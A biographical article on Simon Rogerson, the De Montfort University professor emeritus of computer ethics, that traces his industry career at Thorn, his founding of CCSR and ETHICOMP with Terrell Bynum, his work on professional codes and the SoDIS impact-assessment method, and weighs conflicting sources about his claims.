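# Simon Rogerson: from industry computing to professor emeritus of computer ethics

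## From industry programmer to lecturer in computer ethics, 1972–1994

Simon Rogerson is professor emeritus in computer ethics at De Montfort University in Leicester, England. He worked in industrial computing from 1972 to 1983 and then taught at Leicester Polytechnic, which became De Montfort University in 1992. In 1995 he launched the university's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR). That year he and the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum also launched the ETHICOMP conferences on computing and ethics. Most of the evidence for his career before 1995 comes from Rogerson himself, in a long CV, an interview and articles that look back on his career.

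Computer ethics is the study of the moral and social questions that arise when people make and use computers. Rogerson, in *Reimagining digital technology for everybody*, now prefers the name digital ethics, which he defines as integrating technology and human values so that the technology "advances the values, rather than doing damage to them". Rogerson (1997), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, used almost the same wording for the overall goal of what he then called information ethics, where technology was also meant to protect human values.

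*A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) collects definitions from other writers, who define the field by its subject matter. Walter Maner, who coined the name in 1976 while teaching medical ethics, used it for the ethical problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. James Moor wrote in 1985 that computers create a "policy vacuum" by letting people do new things for which there are no rules, or only poor ones, and that somebody has to work out and justify better ones. Deborah Johnson, whose textbook came out the same year, saw familiar problems of ownership, power, privacy and responsibility in new forms. Rogerson's definition instead sets an aim for the people who build and use technology. It leaves open which values count and what a designer should do when two conflict, as when a hospital records system makes treatment safer by letting more staff see private details.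 It reads rather like a design requirement, as one might expect from someone who came to the subject through systems development.

### Eleven years at Thorn

Rogerson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists one degree, a BSc in computational science from the University of Dundee in 1972. The other qualifications listed are memberships and fellowships of professional bodies, starting with his 1980 membership of what is now the Chartered Management Institute. He lists no doctorate, and Times Higher Education (1995) called him "Mr Rogerson" in its report on the new research centre.

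Business computing was about twenty years old when Rogerson joined it. *Future vision* (Rogerson, 2015) dates its beginning to 1951, when J. Lyons & Co., a British tea and cake company, built a computer to manage the daily restocking of its teashops. By 1972, he recalls, firms relied on computing in every part of the business, but it was still a back-office function whose specialists had little business experience. Computer ethics barely existed. Maner had not yet named it, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US-based international society of computing professionals, did not adopt the code of ethics that Bynum describes until 1973.

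Rogerson's first employer was Thorn Lighting, a manufacturer of lamps and light fittings, where he rose from programmer to senior systems analyst between 1972 and 1976. Systems analysts then found out what a department needed and wrote a specification, from which programmers wrote and tested the instructions for a particular job, such as a payroll run or a stock count. The training courses in his CV cover Fortran, a language for numerical work, and PLAN, the low-level language of the 1900 series mainframes made by the British firm ICL. They also cover IBM's assembler and one of its operating systems, so Thorn probably ran machines from both makers or changed from one to the other in those years.

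Rogerson's publication list includes a few items from this period. In March 1975 he contributed an appendix on a statistical analysis system for the ICL 1900 series to a reference manual by R. K. Drane. That December he and R. Aldworth gave a talk, "The machine that saw the light", to the Leicester centre of the IES (presumably the Illuminating Engineering Society), and they repeated it in Cardiff in 1976. In July 1977 he spoke in Potters Bar to the National Housewives Register, a network of women's discussion groups, on "The most misquoted, misused, misunderstood machine". The title is weak evidence of an early interest in ethics, since a computer manager might have given such a talk simply to explain what computers do.

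He was technical systems manager from 1976 to 1981 and computer services manager from 1981 to 1983. The CV has no description of either job. Technical systems managers generally looked after the operating systems, equipment and technical standards that other programmers depended on, while computer services managers ran computing as a service to the rest of the firm and were responsible for staff, budgets and complaints. This fits Rogerson's own summary of his industrial career, which goes from programming through systems analysis and project management to managing IT services. It also fits the courses he took in project management, business practice and the financial side of data processing.

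Rogerson lists his employer as Thorn Lighting Ltd until 1976 and Thorn EMI Plc from then on, but Thorn EMI did not exist until late 1979, when Thorn Electrical Industries, the lighting company's parent, took over the music and electronics group EMI. The later name is therefore right for his last post there but too early for the first three years of the post before it. He may have moved in 1976 from the lighting company to another part of the group and later used the group's newer name for the whole period. Or he may have stayed at the lighting company. *Papers of Simon Rogerson, Emeritus Professor of Computer Ethics* (Short, 2021), a blog post from the university's archive, places his entire industrial career at Thorn Lighting in Leicester. In either case the slip looks harmless. The same list has him at "De Montfort University" from 1988, four years before the polytechnic took that name,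 so he seems to have habitually used employers' later names for earlier periods.

Anyone wanting to settle the point could begin with the papers Rogerson gave to the university. The National Archives' catalogue entry for the collection, *research and teaching notes, conference papers, reports, press cuttings*, gives its dates as 1972 to 2021, and Short confirms that it goes back to his time at Thorn Lighting. Rogerson sorted and listed the material before handing it over, so the collection is his own selection, though the documents may still date from the time they describe.

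### Teaching at Leicester Polytechnic

Rogerson left Thorn for Leicester Polytechnic in 1983. Short writes that he joined as "a lecturer in Computing", but Rogerson gives his grade as senior lecturer both in his CV and in ACM Computers & Society's *Making A Difference Award (2005)*, an interview with Ken Himma. Senior lecturer is the better reading, because Short is probably using "lecturer" for anyone who lectures, whereas the CV lists successive grades, including a promotion to principal lecturer in 1988.

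The interview took place in the summer of 2009, four years after the 2005 award. Rogerson tells Himma that he has just returned from teaching a summer school on the social impact of computing at Gdańsk University of Technology. His CV dates that course to 18–23 July 2009 and the interview's publication to September 2009. He was therefore speaking some twenty-six years after leaving industry, about a change of mind that he places in the early 1990s.

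According to one account, Rogerson moved to Leicester under a government initiative to draw people from the IT industry into higher education. In 1983 the government did provide extra money for information technology courses and for "new blood" posts, mainly in science and technology, but it went to universities, and Leicester was still a polytechnic, with different funding. Rogerson mentions no scheme in the CV's employment list or in the interview, and neither does Short. The account is plausible, since polytechnics may well have had a parallel programme, but confirming it would require a letter of appointment or similar evidence.

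Rogerson told Himma that his role at the polytechnic was to give final-year computer science undergraduates and master's students a sense of how IT work really went. His early publications are on the same subject. He wrote in 1985 on using case projects to teach systems analysis, and published *A Casebook for Systems Development* with four co-authors in 1986 and a *Project Skills Handbook* in 1989. He led the MSc in Computing from 1985 to 1989. He also kept working for outside clients, on a production management system for Scott Bader, a patient records system for Leicestershire Health Authority and a pricing system for a manufacturer of adhesive tape. In 1987 he ran a course on data protection for a housing association, the earliest entry in his CV related to what would later count as computer ethics.

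In 1990 the School of Computing Sciences launched a degree in business information systems, with Rogerson as founding course leader. Such degrees combine computing with the running of organisations, so that graduates can judge a system's purpose as well as build it. The Leicester degree also had a European element. Rogerson's conference papers of 1992 and 1993 discuss language teaching for information systems students, and another covers work placements in Europe. He also taught a final-year module, Systems Development Management, which according to Short had a component on professionalism that covered responsibility, integrity, confidentiality and impartiality. These are duties of the individual practitioner, who could meet them all while working on a system that harmed people outside the firm. The later ethics module was meant to cover these wider effects.

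His research at the time was on information systems rather than ethics. With Christine Fidler he studied management support systems, which supply managers with information for planning and decisions rather than process routine transactions such as orders and wages. In his CV he dates an investigation of their use in British organisations to 1991–1995. He and Fidler also studied strategic information systems planning, the methods by which an organisation decides which systems it needs, and tried to classify the competing methods so that a firm could choose among them. The work led to papers from 1993 onwards and a book, *Strategic Management Support Systems*, in 1996. That year they also gave a paper in Toronto subtitled "An Ethical Analysis", which connected this research with his work on ethics.

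### The argument from system failure

Rogerson has explained his turn to ethics in much the same way on several occasions. He says that most of the systems he worked on in industry failed, because their developers looked at the task too narrowly. He argues that ethics widens the view, so developers who take it seriously should produce fewer failures. Some steps in this argument are better supported than others.

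Rogerson's claim about failure rests on his memory, and his two accounts differ. In the ACM Computers & Society interview he says that of success and failure he had experienced "little of the former and a lot of the latter", and that this was typical of IT professionals at the time. Six years later, in the 2015 article, he wrote more mildly of "many systems, some of which failed". He doesn't name a Thorn system, give a count or define failure in either place, though his remark about trying to get systems to "produce useful output for client departments" suggests a practical standard. The examples in the article are all much later: a computer upgrade for the National Health Service in England, scrapped in 2011 at a cost of around £10 billion; a 2012 breakdown that held up thousands of visa applications; and a crash at the Royal Bank of Scotland that brought a £56 million fine in 2014. They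 are good evidence that large systems still fail, but not of how often, since he chose them because they made headlines, and they are no evidence about a lighting manufacturer in the 1970s.

The charge of narrowness has more support. Rogerson recalls that sharing his experience with students made him see how little current practice did to reduce the risk of failure, and he concluded that practitioners were "too close to the technological problem". He didn't invent this diagnosis years later, since Rogerson and Bynum (1995) wrote in *Cyberspace* that past methods of developing systems had focused mainly on technological and economic issues, and they wanted social and ethical considerations added. The Gdańsk summer school adds a little support. The students all worked full time in the industry, and many told Rogerson that they had never thought about how their work might harm people or the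 environment, though he had just spent a week teaching them about the subject, which may have influenced what they said.

*Ethical Analysis of Software Failure Cases*, a 1996 conference paper by Rahanu, Davies and Rogerson, is the most direct attempt to connect narrowness with failure. They examined one failed system in full and reported similar analyses of nine more, looking for neglected professional duties. They found that neglect of certain duties often accompanied failure. Rogerson was a co-author, so the paper is not independent confirmation. A more serious problem is that all ten cases were failures. If developers neglect the same duties just as often on successful projects, the neglect doesn't explain the failures, and only a comparison with successful projects could rule that out.

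In the early 1990s Rogerson came across the work of Deborah Johnson, and then that of Moor, Bynum, Donald Gotterbarn and Chuck Huff. He describes himself to Himma as a practical man looking outwards for solutions who met academics, mostly philosophers, looking inwards to explain what they had observed. "I was hooked!" he says. Ethics could lead to better systems by widening developers' view. A developer who asks whom a system will affect may discover in time that the staff who have to use it will find it unworkable. But other disciplines also widen the view, among them the study of organisations and the design of work, and Rogerson does not explain why ethics should do it better. Some failures also have little to do with breadth of view, and he himself attributes the collapse of the health service project to technical and contractual problems. Ethicists also use "failure" in a different sense,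 which covers a system that works perfectly but treats people unjustly, even if the client who ordered it considers it a success. The case for teaching ethics to developers is arguably stronger if it rests on systems of that sort, since it then holds even if ethics never rescues a late or broken project.

Rogerson later worked on the Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS), a procedure meant to make the wider view usable. It helps developers find out whom a project may harm before they build it. But when he looked back in 2015 over twenty years of computer ethics, he found much observation and analysis and very little change in practice.

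Rogerson says in the interview that he was convinced of the problem by the early 1990s, but no title in his CV's publication list contains the word "ethics" before 1994. That year he wrote a De Montfort working paper on ethics as "the guardian of society", and he gives 1994 as the start of his research on ethics and professionalism. Short writes that in October 1994 he developed a module called Computer Ethics, on the social context of computing. It was the first ethics module that the School of Computing Sciences had offered. American universities were well ahead. In 1995 Rogerson and Bynum noted that the United States already had textbooks, journals and research centres in the subject, and that accrediting bodies there required computing degrees to include teaching on social and ethical effects. Rogerson launched CCSR at the first ETHICOMP conference in March 1995.

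## The research centre, the conference, the journal and the chair

Rogerson launched CCSR at ETHICOMP95, a conference held at De Montfort University from 28 to 30 March 1995. The following week, Tony Durham reported in *Companies offered ethics advice* (Times Higher Education, 1995) that delegates from 14 countries supported, in principle, a worldwide network of centres that would provide information about socially responsible computing and take discussion of it further. Rogerson was working on the network with Bynum, who directed the Research Center on Computing and Society at Southern Connecticut State University. It is unclear how far they got. In his CV, Rogerson lists a seat on the advisory board of Bynum's centre from 1995 to 2013, but the two centres' directors were already working together, so the seat doesn't show that a wider network formed.

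CCSR was to combine research with consultancy, education and training. Its researchers would study privacy, fraud, obscenity, the devaluing of jobs and a possible gulf between people with and without information. Their later projects stayed close to this plan. Rogerson lists £90,000 from the British government for work on electronic voting in 2001–2002 and £65,000 for evaluating programmes on social inclusion and information and communication technology (ICT) in 2003–2004. He also lists two European Union projects that began in 2009 and were worth about €1.9 million together, but he does not give the university's share. He and his colleagues also sent the government responses on identity cards, encryption and electronic commerce.

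### The ethical audit

The launch report included an offer of help to businesses. Rogerson told Times Higher Education that organisations should undertake "some sort of ethical audit". The auditor would examine everything from a company's mission statement to the computer systems it installed, concentrating on the "ethical hot spots". Rogerson continued to use this term, later spelled "ethical hotspots", for any point in the making or use of a system where moral problems are likely to arise.

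His example was the bargaining between users and managers over what a new system should do and what it should cost. Users ask for features that would make their work easier or safer, and managers, who hold the budget, ask what they can leave out. Rogerson said that this often involved extensive political manoeuvring. The resulting specification may therefore reflect who had more influence in the company, though it looks like a neutral list of requirements to the programmers who receive it. An auditor would presumably ask who took part, what they gave up and who would bear the consequences, including customers or patients who had no say.

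The comparison with a financial audit is loose. An accountant checks a company's books against standards the profession has already agreed, but Rogerson named no such standard for the ethical audit and didn't explain what would happen to a company that failed. There is little sign that companies took up the offer. None of the consultancy jobs in Rogerson's CV is called an ethical audit. Those for 1995 are mostly ordinary reviews and plans of information systems, for clients such as Business Link Leicestershire, and the closest to ethics in 1996 was a programme for Leicester City Council on the responsibilities of IT users. In SoDIS, Rogerson later returned to the idea of looking for trouble spots before a system goes live.

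### The article of June 1995

In an article published on 9 June 1995, after the conference, Rogerson and Bynum began by describing how people depend on national insurance, driving licence and bank account numbers to deal with the state and with companies. They wrote that people without these numbers become "invisible non-citizens". They expected wealth and power to go to those who could create and use computing successfully. To prevent this from leading to social turmoil, they called for action on three topics, which had also been the main themes of ETHICOMP95.

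Ethical development concerns how people build systems. Professionals should identify and debate the dilemmas a proposed system raises, and involve the client who pays for it and the people who will use it. Mary Prior of De Montfort went further at the conference and suggested that every computer professional take a Hippocratic oath to work for the benefit of society. Ethical technology means examining each technical advance before anyone applies it to a business or social problem, much as drug companies weigh the benefits and dangers of a new medicine. Ethical application covers strategies for using technology, and Rogerson and Bynum thought lawmakers would probably have the greatest influence in this area. One of their examples was how to keep the poor from being shut out of jobs, education and medical care as these move onto the network.

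The comparison with medicines is the weakest part of the scheme. A new drug has a few intended uses, and its makers can test it for those. A database program can hold library loans or a list of political suspects, and nobody can tell which from the program alone, so examining the technology soon means examining its applications. Drug companies are also careful because they can't sell a medicine without a licence. Rogerson and Bynum proposed no licensing body for computing, and without one a computer company would have much less reason to hold back a profitable product.

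### A practical field or a philosophical one

ETHICOMP was not the only conference on computing and ethics for long. Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry (CEPE) was running by 1997, when Rogerson and Gotterbarn gave a paper there, and the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), founded in 2000, sponsors it. The fullest comparison comes from Stahl and Ess (2015), in *20 years of ETHICOMP*, an editorial in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* (JICES). They write that INSEIT tends to emphasise philosophy and computer science within universities, while ETHICOMP also reaches out to the people who design, build and maintain systems for a living. (They give the P in CEPE as "Professional", a slip that rather hides the contrast.)

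The difference between ETHICOMP and CEPE is one of emphasis. The first ETHICOMP had a mixed programme, as the conference page at Southern Connecticut State University shows. Maner spoke on the ethical problems unique to information technology, Jacques Berleur on a framework for professional codes, and Elizabeth France, then Britain's data protection registrar, on privacy and the European Union. Jeroen van den Hoven's paper treated information as a "primary good", the philosopher John Rawls's term for things that people want whatever else they want. Many people attend both series. Rogerson served on CEPE's programme committees in 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2013 and on INSEIT's board from 2000 to 2007.

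He nevertheless had a firm view of what the field should be. In his interview with ACM Computers & Society, he described a range of opinion from a "philosophical-only position" to a broadly interdisciplinary one, and placed himself at the interdisciplinary end. He argued that ICT is a practical domain, that people use it in a world whose problems cross disciplines, and that the study of its ethics therefore has to draw on several disciplines too. He accepted that work on conceptual foundations was essential, but only if it helped to make technology beneficial and harmless. Otherwise, he thought, the field risked becoming a vehicle for "exhibiting our intellectual cleverness". He said that this view had influenced how ETHICOMP was run since 1995.

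The argument shows that somebody has to bring the disciplines together, but not that every conference must. Philosophers could work out the concepts at one meeting and engineers could apply them at another. Rogerson's best reply would probably be that, in his own experience in industry, nobody had passed such ideas on to the people building systems.

Philosophers have argued the opposite in several ways. In their June article, Bynum and Rogerson reported the view of Bynum's colleague Krystyna Gorniak that Bentham and Kant built their systems in response to a world changed by printing and industry. She thought a world of telemedicine and virtual meetings would need a new theory of similar power, which would probably come from computer ethics. The history is suggestive, but it shows only that the great theories came after new technologies, and people still apply Bentham's and Kant's ideas to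 computers. Richard Volkman makes a more practical argument, which Stahl and Ess summarise. He thinks teaching professionals to comply with rules is unlikely to work because the motive comes from outside. Theory can help them see for themselves what matters, and people who care about something need less policing.

The ethical audit gives another reason to want foundations. An auditor can discover, without any philosophy, that managers cut a safety feature to save money. But to judge whether the saving justified the risk, the auditor needs some account of fairness. Bynum, Rogerson's co-director, seems to have felt this need more strongly than Rogerson did. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computer and Information Ethics*, calls the subject a "philosophical field" and gives a section to its metaphysical foundation. Despite this difference, the two men ran ETHICOMP together for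 eighteen years.

Stahl and Ess consider it open to debate how far the ETHICOMP community has changed practice, and they name the community itself as its most important achievement. They chaired the 2014 and 2015 conferences, and Stahl directed CCSR after Rogerson, so their doubts about practical change carry more weight than their praise. The papers also suggest that no single topic dominated the conference. *A short history of ETHICOMPs* analysed the first eight meetings and found that the largest topic was the development and promotion of, and access to, computer science, with 11.56% of the papers. Education followed with 9.11%, and the need for ethical and professional guidelines with 8.99%.

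The scattered figures for the size of the series count different things. The steering committee's website for ETHICOMP gives around 800 papers at eleven conferences, or about 73 per conference. The page is undated, but Rogerson's CV places the eleventh conference in April 2010 and the twelfth in September 2011, so the figure probably dates from between the two. Stahl and Ess report more than 90 submissions for 2015, and the committee's minutes for ETHICOMP (2021) record 82 abstracts and 46 full papers. Since reviewers reject some submissions, these numbers fit a conference of fairly constant size better than the continued growth that Stahl and Ess describe. ETHICOMP was still inviting interdisciplinary papers and papers from practitioners for its 2025 conference in Lisbon.

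### Who founded ETHICOMP

According to an author note on INSEIT's site, Rogerson launched CCSR at the first ETHICOMP, "which he conceived and co-directed until 2013". Short uses the same seven words in the university's archive blog, so very likely one text comes from the other or both come from Rogerson, and they count as one source. The note at TechTarget, a technology publisher, credits him with founding the series and does not mention Bynum.

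Sources closer to the conference name both men. The 1995 conference page lists Bynum and Rogerson as directors, the steering committee calls them "founders and joint directors", and Stahl and Ess write that the two brought the first group of scholars together. Times Higher Education's *IT ethics* (1995), a notice printed before the event, gives only Rogerson as the contact, but he worked at the host university and would have been the obvious person to write to. "Conceived" may still be accurate if Rogerson had the idea and then recruited Bynum, but confirming that would take a letter or an early planning paper. Calling Rogerson simply the "founder" gives him too much credit, because the joint founding is well documented.

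Sources also differ on when his co-directorship ended. The author note and Short give 2013, whereas Rogerson's own list of memberships gives 1995–2015. His list of conferences mostly supports 2013, because the last one he claims to have co-directed was in Kolding, Denmark, that year, and Stahl and Ess chaired the next two. He may have kept the title until the twentieth anniversary without running another conference. By then, more people shared the job. Southern Connecticut State University lists five directors for 2011, three of them from the host, Sheffield Hallam University.

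### The 1998 chair

Rogerson's CV lists him as principal lecturer until 1995 and professor from 1998, with only the directorship of CCSR in between. The earliest report of the chair is in *On the move* (1998), Times Higher Education's appointments column of 16 October, which records that he had become "professor in computer ethics". The column describes one of the other appointees as Britain's first professor of academic innovation and another as the first journalist in his role, but it does not call Rogerson the first in his. The omission is only weak evidence that he wasn't, since such columns usually rely on what universities send in.

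The claim that Rogerson was the first professor of computer ethics came later, and it grew from the UK to Europe. The University of Dundee's *Internet ethics* (2001), announcing a public lecture by its former student, called him "the UK's first professor in computer ethics". The legal news service Out-Law was calling him Europe's first by 26 April 2006, the date Rogerson gives for the article. He lists two other outlets that covered the same speech within two days, so all three probably worked from a press release. An undated 3BL Media notice about an award he won in 2005 also uses "Europe's first" and could be slightly older. Short, INSEIT and TechTarget repeat it. None of them gives any evidence or appears to have checked for other candidates, and there is at least one serious rival.

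Rafael Capurro, a philosopher who published on moral issues in information science in 1985, gives his post on his website as professor of information science and information ethics at Stuttgart Media University from 1986 to 2009. That would put him twelve years ahead of Rogerson. But the university took that name only in 2001, so the entry is at least partly retrospective, and "ethics" may have been added to his title later too. The earliest dated evidence of "ethics" in his title is a list of the European Commission's ethics advisers appointed in April 2001, three years after Rogerson's appointment. The list, reproduced in *Forschung und Praxis*, gives his title as Professor of Information Management and Information Ethics.

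Rogerson could not easily argue that information ethics is a different subject from computer ethics, because he called his own field information ethics in 1997, and Bynum treats the two names as labels for one branch of ethics. He may well have been the first professor in Europe with "computer ethics" in his title. Whether he was Europe's first professor of the subject depends on when Stuttgart added "information ethics" to the title of Capurro's post, which an appointment letter or an old staff directory there could settle.

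Rogerson gave his inaugural lecture, "E.Society – Panacea or apocalypse? The rights and wrongs of the Information Age", on 26 May 1999. He had used the first part of the title for a conference paper the previous July. *A moral maze for the wired generation* (Rogerson, 2000), an extract from a Royal Society of Arts lecture, gives a fair idea of what he was saying in public at the time. In one example, a team may write a program of 100,000 lines that no single member fully understands. Testing all of it thoroughly is an enormous task, so somebody must decide when to stop, knowing that the program may still fail. In another, office software may save money while causing strain injuries, breaking up social groups at work and putting people out of work. A third example, a bank employee who diverted fractions of pence from customers' transactions into his own account, shows what computers make possible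 but is less useful, because it is plainly theft and judging it doesn't require an ethicist.

Rogerson again asked developers to look beyond technical and economic issues, this time giving equal regard to ethical and social ones, so that ethical computing happens by design rather than by luck. He said that law and regulation might act as a safeguard, but that people's willingness to use technology sensitively was what really mattered. He made the same points in almost the same words in the 2006 speech that Out-Law reported. This emphasis on willingness fits poorly with the model he and Bynum had held up in 1995, the drug industry, because companies there don't rely on willingness alone. It also doesn't address what to do about developers who aren't willing.

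From 2000 to 2005 Rogerson chaired the faculty committee that reviewed research on human subjects, and in 2001–2002 he was acting head of the Department of Information Systems. He also held a visiting research professorship at Charles Sturt University in Australia in 2005–2006.

### The journal and the research students

Rogerson founded JICES and says he was its editor in chief from 2002 to 2021. Volume 13 appeared in 2015 and volume 19 in 2021, so the first must have appeared in 2003, presumably after a year of preparation. He therefore edited all nineteen volumes, though not always alone. In his list of editorial boards, Capurro names N. Ben Fairweather, who often wrote with Rogerson, as editor alongside Rogerson.

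*20 years of ETHICOMP* opened a special issue of JICES that closed with an article by Rogerson. He edited the journal and had co-founded the conference it was celebrating. Such overlap is common in small academic fields, and Stahl and Ess declared their own part in the conferences, but neither the journal nor the conference is a good independent source on the other.

He also co-edited the *ETHICOMP Journal* from 2004 to 2013 and served on the editorial boards of other journals, including *Ethics and Information Technology* from 1998 and *Telematics & Informatics* from 2001 to 2009. He had earlier brought the subject to business readers in *Focus* (1997), part of an issue of a business ethics review, for which he edited and introduced five papers from a European conference. The same issue announced an occasional feature on the internet by members of CCSR.

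Rogerson lists 18 PhDs and 3 MPhils as completed supervisions from 1999 to 2015. One student took both degrees, so the list covers twenty people. He does not say whether he was the main supervisor in each case, which the title pages of the theses could show. Only six of the PhD titles contain the word "ethics" or "ethical". One of these is Rahanu's 1999 thesis, which grew out of the work on failed systems and included software that reasons from past cases. Seven of the 21 theses are about the Arab world, mostly the adoption of online government, commerce or education in countries such as Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Libya. Others cover privacy, electronic learning, health workers' attitudes to artificial intelligence and the effect of ICT on Leicester's Muslim community. This range fits his view of the field as interdisciplinary.

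In 2010, after fifteen years as director of CCSR, Rogerson gave up that post and his chair and became professor emeritus. Four of his PhD students had not yet finished, and the last did so in 2015.

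## Professional codes, an assessment method and honours

While he ran CCSR, Rogerson also worked for professional bodies. These bodies have to deal with developers who aren't willing to act well, whom his lecture of 2000 left out, and they usually do so through a code of ethics. *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing* (Loui and Miller, 2007) describes such codes as expressing computing professionals' obligations to clients, employers, other professionals and the public. Professionals can use the code to decide what to do about an ethical problem. A programmer whose manager wants to skip a safety test can also cite a clause rather than a personal objection, and a professional body can discipline a member who breaks the code.

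Professional codes in computing are weakest on discipline. A doctor who loses registration has to stop practising, but in most places anybody can write software for a living without joining a professional society. The ACM and the British Computer Society (BCS) can at most expel a member and withdraw any title that depends on membership. Texas created a licence for software engineers, but that was an exception.

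The wording of a code also limits which questions it can settle. Under the Software Engineering Code that Rogerson helped to write, engineers should approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. That rules out releasing an untested program to meet a deadline, but the programming team in Rogerson's lecture would still have to decide when to stop testing.

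Agreeing on a code across borders is even harder. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), whose members are mostly national computing societies, began work on a worldwide code in 1988. According to IFIP (2012), Jan Holvast wrote in 1996 that a code acceptable to all members would be "an impossible task", and the group in charge concluded that nobody could mandate a universal one. IFIP eventually adopted a code in 2020, adapted from the ACM's.

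People who behave well may not consult a code. Huff and Furchert (2014) write that the "moral exemplars" in a study of admired computing professionals did not cite the code because they had practised ethical design until it became automatic. Age may also explain this, since Huff (2008), in *Good Computing*, counts 15 of the 24 exemplars as retired or in the last decade of their careers. Most of them had therefore formed their working habits long before the Software Engineering Code existed. The study can't show how a code affects people who learn it as students.

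### Rogerson's part in four codes

The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice was a joint project of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society. Rogerson lists himself as an executive member of the working group from 1995 to 2000. The code's printed credits also show him on a three-person executive committee, with Donald Gotterbarn as chair and Keith Miller as the other member, followed by a longer list of members. The three published a version in November 1997 and the approved code in October 1999.

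The Institute for the Management of Information Systems (IMIS), a British professional body, paid for Rogerson's work on a code of conduct for computing professionals. According to one account, he led the development of its code of ethics. The evidence given is an April 2000 article in the institute's journal by S. McRobb, Rogerson and N. Ben Fairweather. Rogerson may well have led the project, since he directed the centre where Fairweather worked, but an article that lists McRobb first doesn't establish this, and he doesn't claim it in his CV.

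Rogerson says he led the BCS task force on its Code of Practice from 2003 to 2005. A code of practice covers how a competent practitioner runs a project or tests a program, while a code of ethics covers the duties behind the work. The claim rests on his word, but it is specific enough that it could be checked against the society's minutes. It also fits his other work there, on the ethics committee from 1999 to 2006 and then in the BCS Ethics Group until 2013.

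Rogerson had a smaller part in the ACM's 2018 Code of Ethics. He had belonged to the ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics since 2007, and he describes his 2017–2018 work as an evaluation of the revised code. The credits list him as an ordinary member of the task force, below an executive that Gotterbarn again chaired. Rogerson contributed to all four codes, helped to direct one, and probably led another, the BCS code.

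Developers still have to work out which clauses of a code matter for their project. In 2000 Rogerson, J. Weckert and C. Simpson published an ethical review that brought together the Australian Computer Society's code and SSADM, a method of systems analysis widely used in British government. SoDIS goes further by making ethical questions part of project planning.

### The Software Development Impact Statement

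Managers usually ask whether a software project will be late, cost too much or fail to do what the client ordered. In *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development*, Gotterbarn and Rogerson (2005) argue that this narrow view is a major contributor to significant software failures. Rogerson drew the same lesson from his years in industry. They add risks that are hard to quantify and include more stakeholders, the people with something to gain or lose from the system.

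The analyst first lists the project's tasks and its stakeholders, including people who will neither pay for the system nor use it. For each combination of a task and a relevant stakeholder, the analyst then answers a set of structured questions, such as whether the task could harm that person. If the answer is yes or perhaps, the analyst records the concern and a remedy, which may mean changing the task or adding a new one. Software guides the analyst through the combinations. The abstract of the American research grant behind the early work, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, lists privacy, access, security, autonomy, safety and harmfulness as dimensions that the questions should uncover.

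Suppose a doctors' surgery orders an appointment system. The project's four tasks are storing patients' details, ranking requests by urgency, sending reminders by text message and reporting missed appointments. Its five stakeholders are patients, their relatives, receptionists, doctors and the practice manager. The analyst answers ten questions about each of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairings of task and stakeholder, or 200 in all, and can quickly answer no to most of them. But pairing reminders with relatives raises a privacy concern, because a relative who shares the patient's phone may read a message that names a clinic. The analyst records this concern and proposes neutral wording, along with a new task of letting patients choose how the surgery contacts them. The new task adds five pairings and fifty questions.

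Real projects are larger. One with 60 tasks and 12 stakeholders has 720 pairings and 7,200 questions, which would take one person 120 hours, or three working weeks, at a minute each. Doubling both lists would raise that to twelve weeks. An analyst can save time by grouping similar tasks or leaving out pairings that look irrelevant, and keeping only a third of the pairings would cut the time to 40 hours. But somebody then has to judge relevance before asking the questions, which can easily reintroduce the narrow view. Answering every question also carries a risk, because a tired analyst who answers "no" thousands of times may miss problems.

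Gotterbarn and Rogerson report that they used the method on projects in different domains on several continents, and that it reduced or eliminated the impact of many previously undetected risks. They call these successes "strong evidence" that narrow objectives are a root cause of failure. Gotterbarn had made a milder claim in *Enhancing Risk Analysis Using Software Development Impact Statements* (2001), where he wrote that a narrow approach "has contributed to" failures. The trials hardly justify the stronger version, because the inventors were judging their own method. Asking more questions will also nearly always turn up more risks, including some that would never have harmed anyone. To show that SoDIS prevents failures, somebody would have to compare similar projects with and without it, and count the hours spent as well as the failures avoided. The trials do support the smaller claim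 that ordinary risk analysis overlooks problems that developers recognise when asked about them.

The method has two further gaps. The analyst considers one task at a time and so can easily miss harm that arises from two tasks together. A postcode in one report and a date of birth in another may each look harmless, but a reader who has both can often identify the patient. SoDIS also offers no obvious way to choose between stakeholders. When safety and privacy conflict, as they can over hospital records, the analyst would record both concerns and the team would still have to decide, though it would do so before anyone had written the program, when changes are easy to make.

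Gotterbarn and Rogerson both deserve credit for SoDIS, but probably not equally. Gotterbarn presented the process and its software under his own name four years before the joint paper. Rogerson had been writing with him on the ethics of project management since at least 1998, and he lists the American grant as collaborative funding.

### Public advice and the offices at IMIS

Rogerson says that in 2005–2006 he wrote the ethics guidelines for applications to the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme, which funded research from 2007 to 2013. According to another account, he led the development of the guidelines for ICT research only. That account is probably more exact, because the roughly three pages of ethical guidelines in the programme's 2013 guide for ICT applicants are specifically about ICT research. Applicants who ignore such guidelines may lose funding, which gives the guidelines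 a force that professional codes lack.

He was one of eight authors of a 2002 British report on implementing electronic voting, with L. Pratchett as first author. He and Fairweather also reported on the technical options to the government department then responsible for local government. The title of a later chapter by Pratchett, M. Wingfield, Fairweather and Rogerson is a question about whether an effective compromise between security and simplicity is possible. Each extra check on a voter's identity makes fraud harder but also complicates voting, especially for people who seldom use a computer.

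His longest service to a professional body was at IMIS. He founded and chaired its East Midlands branch in 1986, sat on its education committee from 1988 to 2004, became a vice president in 2000 and chaired its council from 2009 until 2013. That year the members voted by a large majority to merge with BCS, and their memberships transferred to BCS. Rogerson dates the end of his vice-presidency to 2014, a year after the merger, which may be another small slip. IMIS also paid for CCSR's surveys of practitioners' ethical attitudes and printed his regular column, ETHIcol.

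### Awards, fellowships and certificates

Rogerson's CV mixes honours of very different weight. Sorted by kind, they are:

| Kind | Honour | Year | What it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award | Namur Award, IFIP Working Group 9.2 | 2000 | Raising awareness of the social implications of ICT |
| Award | Making a Difference Award, ACM special interest group on computers and society (SIGCAS) | 2005 | Contributions to society's understanding of the social impacts of computing |
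| Award | International Pioneer and Diversity Award, from two bodies concerned with health | 2006 | Pioneering work and diversity, to judge by the title |
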